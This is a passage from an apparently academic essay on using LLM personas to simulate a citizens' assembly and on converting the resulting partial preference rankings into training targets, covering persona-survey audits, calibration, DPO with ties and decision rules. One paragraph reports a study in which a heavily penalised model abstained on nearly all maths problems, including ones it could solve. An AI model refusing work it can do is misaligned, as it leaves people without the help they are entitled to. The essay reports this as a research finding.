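The same study also built 498 personas from the records of real people surveyed before the Korean public deliberation about two reactors. When support for resuming construction differed by more than 5 points between two groups, the models usually identified the more supportive group. The profiles included political party, which may have helped. But the overall share in favour ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, while the real figure was 57%.

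Letting the personas discuss the question doesn't solve the problem. The real panel's views hardly changed during its three-day session, which ended with 59% for resuming construction. After three rounds of simulated debate, a majority of personas in each of the six models favored halting it. Personas that saw only their own earlier remarks ended within 9 points of those that debated, so a large part of the change didn't depend on other personas' arguments.

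### Audits in other surveys

*Answering the persona, not the person* used much richer profiles. It built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 statements about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each persona.

The personas were good at giving the typical answer for a profile. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same attributes, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' own answers. But Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the actual people the personas were based on, and GPT-5-mini's correlated at 0.26.

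Both models' average answers also differed from the real respondents' average, by about half a standard deviation on a typical question. The two models differed from it in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. For example, both sets of personas were more worried about climate change than the real respondents and more supportive of reducing income differences.

In their survey of Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored simulated samples from 0 to 1 on how closely they resembled the real sample. The score combines five properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups. The best of 37 language models scored 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees it was simulating scored 0.89, and a statistical simulation that used no language model and was fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82.

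This audit also has encouraging results. When the researchers changed a persona from manager to non-manager or back, its answers moved in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups in 99.6% of cases. The average shift was 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 found in people. But the link between managing others and enthusiasm for work is well known, so the models may have learned it from their training text. Group differences on the details of Korean family policy are probably much harder to learn that way.

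The gap remains when models return probabilities instead of text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up on the same employees, tested 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each point on a scale. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities came closer to the real distribution of answers than rounded single answers did. But they predicted each employee's own answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

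The follow-up also compared successive text-generating models in 10 product lines. In five, the newest release scored clearly below an earlier one, so we can't assume that the problem will disappear with the next model. But the score is imprecise. A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models, so we can't tell from the score at this sample size whether those models are better or worse than people.

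In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a respondent's profile helps it predict that person's answers. They used 31 questions and the US respondents from the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B gave the respondent's exact answer 36.6% of the time with a profile and 37.0% without one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.8% and 39.1%. Random guessing would give 27.3%. Both models are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the models an assembly would use today. But an assembly can easily make the same comparison by running its variants once without profiles to see which of its judgments depend on them.

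Some studies of narrower tasks report better results. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a study by Maier and colleagues (2025) of 57 surveys about personal-care products. Their method turned models' written answers into ratings, and reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability people show when surveyed twice. Ranking products by average appeal is a much easier test than predicting how groups divide over a policy.

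### From opinions to intensities

All of these studies test opinions, and none tests whether one persona's preference is stronger than another's by the right amount, so we can't use them to check directly whether the rescaling factors are wrong.

They do provide evidence about the differences dᵢ that the factors multiply. If a persona prefers y and the citizen it represents prefers x, its dᵢ has the wrong sign, and no positive factor can correct it. The Korean results suggest that this happens often.

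The head count can be wrong without the sum of intensities being wrong, because the mistaken preferences might be weak. The Korean study shows some sign of this. When personas rated the two positions separately from 0 to 2, on seven of the eight questions over 99% gave both positions at least 1. Many may have had only a slight preference, which a forced choice turned into a near-unanimous vote. Adding up intensities could reduce this error if the format can record a weak preference.

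The European results point to a more serious problem with forced choice. A profile determines a persona's answer much more than it determines a real person's. The variation in answers produced by profiles, as a share of the total variation among real people, was 0.19 for real respondents, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again produced only 12% of the variation seen among people with similar profiles.

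Forced choice treats consistency as strength of preference, so a persona whose profile contains something close to the topic will seem to care a great deal about it. In GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, the persona's view of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the profile could predict, compared with 14% for human respondents. Every paraphrase uses the same profile, so the exaggeration would appear under all of them.

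### Using several model families

Including models from several companies can help, because their mistakes sometimes differ. On average, Gemini's personas were less trusting of other people than the real respondents were, while GPT-5-mini's were more trusting. A judgment that depended on trust would probably fail under one of these models, and the assembly would rightly leave that comparison undecided.

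But the models share too many errors for agreement between them to be strong evidence. In the Korean study, all six models were on the same side of the human figure on five of the eight questions. If each model had been equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, all six would have been on the same side on about one question in 32.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found something similar among their 37 models, which resembled one another about as much as a typical model resembled the employees. Averaging all the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's. This is a reason to avoid averaging, as Sen's rule does, but the rule is still exposed to errors that the models share.

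Requiring more models to agree can remove mistaken judgments, but it also removes correct ones. In the Korean study, requiring agreement among all six models removes GPT-6-sol's mistake about renewables, along with its correct results on childcare and housing. Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that the remaining judgments are correct.

### Calibrating on people

Researchers could instead ask a sample of real citizens about the same outcomes, in the same formats, and use their answers to correct the personas. To correct the units for a group such as rural Republicans, they could calculate

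k = (spread of the people's utility differences) / (spread of the personas' utility differences)

and multiply the group's rescaling factors by k. If the model triples the group's preferences about guns, k is 1/3 and the exaggeration disappears.

The correction may not carry over to other topics, and a value of k from one topic could make the results on another worse. Profiles produced 5.3 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's answers on whether children should learn obedience, but only about a quarter as much on interest in politics. To match the human standard deviation, we would have to divide the model's by 2.3 on the first question and double it on the second.

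Rescaling also can't correct a shared lean or a reversed preference. That requires changing the utilities, for example by subtracting the average gap between a group's personas and its real members. Measuring that gap requires human answers about the same pair of outcomes. If researchers collected those answers for every pair, they would have surveyed the public already and would have little need for the personas.

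Personas could still make a small survey more precise. Suppose each person in the sample has a matching persona, and thousands more personas represent the wider population. If the sampled people's personas favour x more than the wider set of personas does, the sampled people probably favour x more than the population does, and we can adjust the human average downwards. With the best adjustment, the variance of the estimate falls by a proportion equal to the square of the correlation between personas and people. At Gemini's correlation of 0.28, that is about 8%. A survey of 200 people with unlimited personas would be about as precise as a survey of 217 people without any.

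The remaining use for calibration is to predict preferences about outcomes the survey left out. Researchers can test this by calibrating on half of the surveyed outcomes and comparing the corrected personas with people on the other half. Some predictions will probably be wrong, since the best-matching setup in one of Cummins's studies did badly on new respondents. Showing the models real people's answers is not an easy substitute for calibration, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that it didn't close the gap for the employees in their study.

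### Adding ethical normalisations

Another reply is to put views about fair comparison into the set directly. One element could use range normalisation, another could give everyone's utilities the same spread, and a third could use the global poverty anchors. The set would then include moral positions as well as the effects of prompt wording, and it wouldn't shrink to a single point just because a model became more consistent.

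Checking the results against human respondents is the best answer to the complaint that prompt spread is the wrong thing to measure. Giving every persona the same range corrects only some shared errors. If a model triples a persona's preferences on every topic, equal ranges remove the whole error, but they don't if it triples the preferences on only one topic. Suppose a citizen has a range of 4 and an intensity of 2 on guns, which normalises to 0.5. If the model triples only the intensity on guns, to 6, the range also grows to 6 and the normalised intensity becomes 1. The persona then has twice the influence it should have on guns, and too little on everything else.

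An analyst could also add a normalisation just to remove an unwelcome judgment, so the choice of normalisations needs the same safeguards as the choice of prompts.

### Claiming less

Researchers can avoid the objection by reporting only that x beats y for these personas under these 60 variants. That claim is accurate, and the personas' answers alone can't support a stronger one, but a developer who wants a model to reflect the public's values needs a claim about the public.

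The narrower claim is still useful for deciding what to check. If a judgment fails under any defensible variant, the simulation gives no clear answer about that pair. A judgment that holds under all of them is a candidate for a human survey. In the Korean example, a survey of the three judgments that held would have revealed the mistake about tax benefits.

### Matching human ratings is not enough

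Even if every persona gave exactly the same answers as the citizen it represents, the verdict on the carbon tax could still depend on whose unit is larger, as it did with personas A and B. Ratings, votes, payments and choices between gambles can't show whose unit is larger, because changing the size of a person's unit doesn't change what the person prefers. Calibration questions can't show it either. An outside unit can, but choosing that unit is partly a moral decision.

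Researchers could also ask real citizens how they would compare people. For example, they could ask how many people's mild inconvenience from wearing a mask would outweigh one person's severe illness, or how much larger one person's gain could reasonably count than another's. The answers would vary with wording too, so they would need the same checks as the personas' answers. But the remaining disagreement would be between people about how to weigh one another's interests, which is much closer to what Sen's set is for.

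## Turning a partial ranking into a training target

Sen's rule can leave two outcomes unranked, but a model that may only answer "A" or "B" always has some probability of choosing each. If we then fit one utility number per outcome, those numbers rank every pair, a property decision theorists call *completeness*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that most preference data impose completeness, because the people who supply the data can't answer that two options are incomparable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang similarly argues that training with a single reward function presupposes completeness.

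A single utility function can still agree with every robust judgment. In the earlier worked case, the joint set ranks y above both x and z but leaves the order of x and z undecided. Utilities of 3 for y, 2 for x and 1 for z fit those judgments, and so does swapping the values of x and z. But each assignment also ranks x against z, and the assembly gave no grounds for either order.

### The loss function

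Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned their model with a cross-entropy loss. Let p be the assembly's target probability of choosing x over y, and let q be the model's probability. Ignoring any answers other than "A" and "B", the loss for the pair is

−p·log(q) − (1 − p)·log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when q equals p. With a target of p = 0.8, the loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, falls to 0.50 at q = 0.8 and rises to 0.64 at q = 0.95. A second term penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary instruction-following text, to preserve the model's general abilities.

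A robust judgment shows which option is preferred but not what value p should take. A target of 1 keeps pushing the model towards certainty, so a utility fitted afterwards will show an intense preference even if x barely won under every variant. A fixed target such as 0.9 limits this effect but treats all robust judgments as equally strong.

Undecided pairs don't even have a direction. Developers could treat them in four ways:

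| Treatment | Effect on the pair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label it 50-50 | Pushes the model towards indifference | Contradicts robust judgments about other pairs |
| Leave it out | No direct training | Existing preferences and generalisation fill the gap |
| Keep the interval | Allows any probability found across the variants | The model can still settle anywhere inside it |
| Use a second rule or ask people | Gives the pair an order | The order depends on a further choice |

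### Why 50-50 is usually wrong

Under the three variants, x's total minus z's total was −1, −4 and +0.5. An option x⁺ that is identical to x except for an extra 0.1 for persona A is robustly better than x, because A's factor is 1 under every variant. The differences between x⁺ and z are −0.9, −3.9 and +0.6, so that pair is still undecided. It would stay undecided for any improvement to A of less than 4.

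Labelling both undecided pairs 50-50 would make x⁺ equal to x, just as calling each of Nero's two fires equal to no fire would make the fires equal to each other. Wang uses this test, which philosophers call the *small-improvement test*, to tell incomparable options from equal ones.

We can calculate the damage with a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each outcome one score and sets the log-odds of choosing x over z equal to the difference between their scores. Suppose the training labels are 90% for x⁺ over x and 50% for either one over z. The best-fitting scores give x⁺ a 76% chance against x instead of 90%. They also place z between the two, giving x⁺ a 64% chance against z and x a 36% chance. With ten outcomes like z, each labelled 50% against both x⁺ and x, the chance for x⁺ against x falls to 57%. A language model fine-tuned on separate pairs could in principle match all the labels, but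 then no single utility would describe its choices.

The loss function is the same whether 50% means "equal" or "we don't know", and Wang notes that evenly spread probabilities can come from uncertainty as well as from equality. The problem remains even if all outcomes are comparable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues against incomplete rankings of outcomes, partly from the assumption that one gamble can be better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. If that argument succeeds, either x and z are exactly equal, or one is better and the assembly failed to find out which. But x and x⁺ can't both be exactly equal to z.

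The same label can also have a different effect under a different training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its ideal result, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out, is

new odds of x over z = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

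where β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. At p = 0.5 the last factor is 1, so the odds don't change. A model that originally chose x nine times in ten would ideally continue to do so under DPO, while the cross-entropy loss would push it towards five in ten.

Chen and colleagues tested training on tied pairs in translation and summarisation. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at the task, but adding them to two DPO variants with an explicit probability of a tie did not. One variant, based on a model by Rao and Kupper, assigns a high probability to a tie when two scores are close.

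A tie option doesn't solve the assembly's problem, because one threshold can't fit the judgments. Suppose one option counts as better than another only when its score is more than t higher, and let x⁺⁺ be a further small improvement on x⁺. To record the robust improvements from x to x⁺ and from x⁺ to x⁺⁺, x⁺⁺ must score more than 2t above x. But if x and x⁺⁺ are both undecided against z, each must score within t of z, so they can't be more than 2t apart.

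### What fills the gap when pairs are left out

Leaving out unclear pairs is common. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) discarded ties and kept 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600 comparisons. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, compared leaving ties out with labelling them 50-50 and found small, inconsistent differences. Both candidates in each of its ties had exactly the same measured error, so the result doesn't apply to undecided pairs.

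A model still assigns preference probabilities to pairs that were left out of its training. When Chen and colleagues trained translation models only on clear preferences, the models gave most tied pairs a probability near 0 or 1. In one comparison, a classifier based on the trained model's scores identified 87% of clear preferences but only 33% of ties. After training with the Rao-Kupper variant, it identified 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties.

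Some of these extra preferences depend on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the worked case also includes an outcome w, which is the same as x except that persona A gets 0.2 less. The assembly robustly prefers both x and y to w, while z and w are undecided. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the robust judgments, with a target of 90% for each, gives x and z the same score when w is left out. When w is included, the model gives x a 64% chance against z. Adding a slightly worse version of z instead would put z ahead.

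Reward models, which score possible answers, can also inherit biases from the pretrained model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma models with the same preference data and settings. They then scored every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

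With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training but never closed. In further runs, reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. The 2025 assembly supplied 10,196 training questions, but these were much closer to the values it was trying to change, so we can't compare the two numbers directly. Christian and colleagues also didn't remove particular pairs to see what replaced them. Still, their results make it likely that existing preferences will survive where an assembly gives no instruction. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is one preference that a developer might preserve by accident this way.

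### Keeping the interval

Another option is to convert the difference in totals under each variant, D, into a probability and keep the lowest and highest values. With the formula 1/(1 + e^(−D)), the worked case gives these targets:

| Choice | D under the three variants | Allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| y over x | +2, +5, +0.5 | 62% to 99% |
| y over z | +1, +1, +1 | 73% |
| x over z | −1, −4, +0.5 | 2% to 62% |
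| x⁺ over x | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 52% |
| x⁺ over z | −0.9, −3.9, +0.6 | 2% to 65% |

The loss is zero inside the interval, and outside it training pushes the model towards the nearer end. Unlike the 50-50 labels, these targets can't contradict one another, because the totals from any single variant satisfy all of them. But the interval widths depend on the conversion formula. If we multiplied every D by ten, most targets would be close to 0% or 100%, so the developer has to choose the formula in advance.

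Each interval must cover the difference between two outcomes' totals rather than the total for a single outcome. Across the variants, y's total runs from 2.5 to 7 and z's from 1.5 to 6. These ranges overlap, although y is ahead by exactly 1 under every variant. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls the comparison of whole ranges *interval dominance* and shows that it rules out fewer options than comparing the options case by case.

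Even with intervals, the finished model will give an exact probability for x over z, and the original model's preferences may determine where in the interval that probability falls. Wang suggests keeping several reward functions with different weights instead. The system has a preference if they all agree, and treats the choice as hard if they conflict. With one function per variant, this is Sen's rule, and it passes the small-improvement test. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang doesn't test it.

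The closest experiments concern disagreement between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators compared the same responses. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at identifying disputed pairs, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that models can learn how contested a comparison is if the training method lets them represent it, although a distribution of annotators' opinions isn't the same as a set of admissible scales.

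Two projects train with partial orders more directly. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) counts two robot videos as tied only if the robots reach the same level of task completion, so that its pairwise labels can serve as constraints for correcting a robot reward model's scores. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) fits a linear reward model to preference data that may be partial or contain cycles. The resulting rankings violated Pareto optimality and a majority-consistency condition less often than those of a linear Bradley-Terry model. Both methods still score every option, so they help to respect the decided pairs but do not preserve the undecided ones. Nobody appears to have trained a model on a partial ranking from a simulated assembly.

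### Letting the model answer "undecided"

A developer could add "undecided" as a third answer, most simply by training on it as a label like "A" and "B". Rewarding a model for abstaining is harder to control, at least in tasks with correct answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With the penalty at a quarter of a critical value, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems. With the penalty at four times the critical value, it abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had previously solved every time.

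*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a similar jump in question answering. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions answered, and further increases gave no gradual control.

A bonus for abstaining may also encourage abstention on the wrong pairs. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a system that chooses between two treatments can abstain and receive their average value plus a fixed bonus. Abstaining is then the better choice whenever the treatments differ in value by less than twice the bonus. But a pair can be undecided without being close in value, as when z beats x by 4 under one variant and loses by 0.5 under another.

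Labels avoid this problem, but the model must also recognise undecided pairs it hasn't seen. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given complete rankings almost always committed to an answer, even when those rankings didn't logically settle the question. When reasoning about partial orders, they sometimes made the opposite mistake and called a settled comparison undetermined. An assembly's developers should test for both errors.

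### Settling the rest by a second rule or by people

An obvious second rule is to use the vote share whenever the sum is undecided. Applied pair by pair, it can produce a cycle. Here are three personas with illustrative utilities:

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| q | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| r | 11 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have a factor of 1, and C's factor is 1 under the first variant and 0.1 under the second. The totals for p, q and r are 22, 13 and 12 under the first variant, and 11.2, 3.1 and 12 under the second. p is robustly better than q because its total is higher under both variants, and the other two pairs are undecided. Majorities prefer q to r and r to p. Adding these votes to the robust judgment gives a cycle, with p above q, q above r, and r above p.

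It is safer to declare one backup set of factors, such as an equal mixture of all the variants, and use it to rank everything. The backup ranking can't contain cycles, and it never contradicts a robust judgment, because robust judgments hold under every mixture. An equal mixture still gives extra weight to near-copies of a prompt, so the developer should mark each judgment that depends on the backup.

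People could settle some pairs instead, but if 30% of the pairs among 373 outcomes were undecided, there would be about 21,000 to judge. Asking a human panel which units are fair would be more efficient. For example, a decision to exclude dollar amounts could settle every pair that only the willingness-to-pay variants had left open. If panel members do judge individual pairs, they too need an "undecided" option. As Wang points out, a person's choice of Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't reveal whether they prefer Lisbon or simply picked one of two incomparable cities.

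### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A model that keeps undecided pairs still has to act, and it can use one of three well-known decision rules. The first is to choose any unbeaten option, which Sen has defended for incomplete rankings. The second, associated with Abraham Wald, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The third, which Leonard Savage proposed in the early 1950s, is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between an option's total and the best total available under the same variant.

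Suppose nine personas each get a utility of 1 from policy M, 0 from policy N and 0.6 from a compromise, C. A tenth cares much more and gets 0, 6 and 4. The nine have a factor of 1, and the tenth has a factor of 0.5 under one variant and 3 under another.

| Policy | Total at 0.5 | Total at 3 | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| N | 3 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7.4 | 17.4 | 7.4 | 1.6 |

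M, N and C are all unbeaten, so the first rule permits any of them. The rule keeps the minority's favourite available but doesn't protect it, because the model may always pick M. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a stricter criterion, *E-admissibility*, which requires an option to come first under at least one member of the set. This criterion doesn't narrow the choice here either, since C comes first when the tenth persona's factor is between 0.9 and 2.7.

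The worst-case rule chooses M because it multiplies the minority's gains by the lowest factor. But this result depends on where we set zero. If we subtract 10 from all the tenth persona's utilities, so that every policy leaves it worse off than some baseline, the worst totals become −21 for M, −12 for N and −12.6 for C. The rule now chooses N. It therefore discounts a minority's gains and magnifies its losses. Persona utilities have no natural zero, so researchers would have to declare a baseline, such as the present situation, and measure it.

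Minimising regret selects the compromise, C. This result depends on the overall scale of each variant but not on the choice of zero, because regret uses only differences within a variant. The table holds the majority's factors at 1. If we instead hold the minority's factor at 1 and rescale the others, the largest regrets are 3 for M and 3.2 for C, so the rule chooses M. If we divide by the average factor, as the fitting procedure does, the rule chooses C again. Only the rule of choosing an unbeaten option depends on neither the zero nor the overall scale.

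That rule also has a problem when choices come in sequence. A model holding x⁺ may swap it for z, because the pair is undecided, and then swap z for x for the same reason. Neither swap breaks the rule, but the model ends up with something robustly worse than it started with. To prevent this, the model would have to keep track of the options it has given up and refuse anything robustly worse than one of them.

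### Records to publish with the target

Other people can judge a training target only if they can separate the assembly's judgments from the developer's additions. The following records would let them do so:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Variants | The preregistered plan, with the results for every variant in it |
| Comparability set | Each persona's factor under each variant, and whether the test used the joint set or the range set |
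| Share decided | The share of pairs with robust judgments, beside the share the Pareto rule decides |
| Labels | The probability or interval used for each pair, and the formula that produced it |
| Rule for the rest | The treatment of undecided pairs, with any backup factors, human decisions and rule for action |
| Results after training | Accuracy on robust judgments, and the model's choices on undecided pairs before and after training |

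Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy against the assembly's majority on all the test questions. For a partial ranking, this measure would count the model as correct for matching an order that the assembly never established. In the last record, developers should therefore calculate accuracy only on robust judgments and report the undecided pairs separately. If the model chose x over z 85% of the time both before and after training, its answer on that pair probably came from the original model rather than the simulated citizens.
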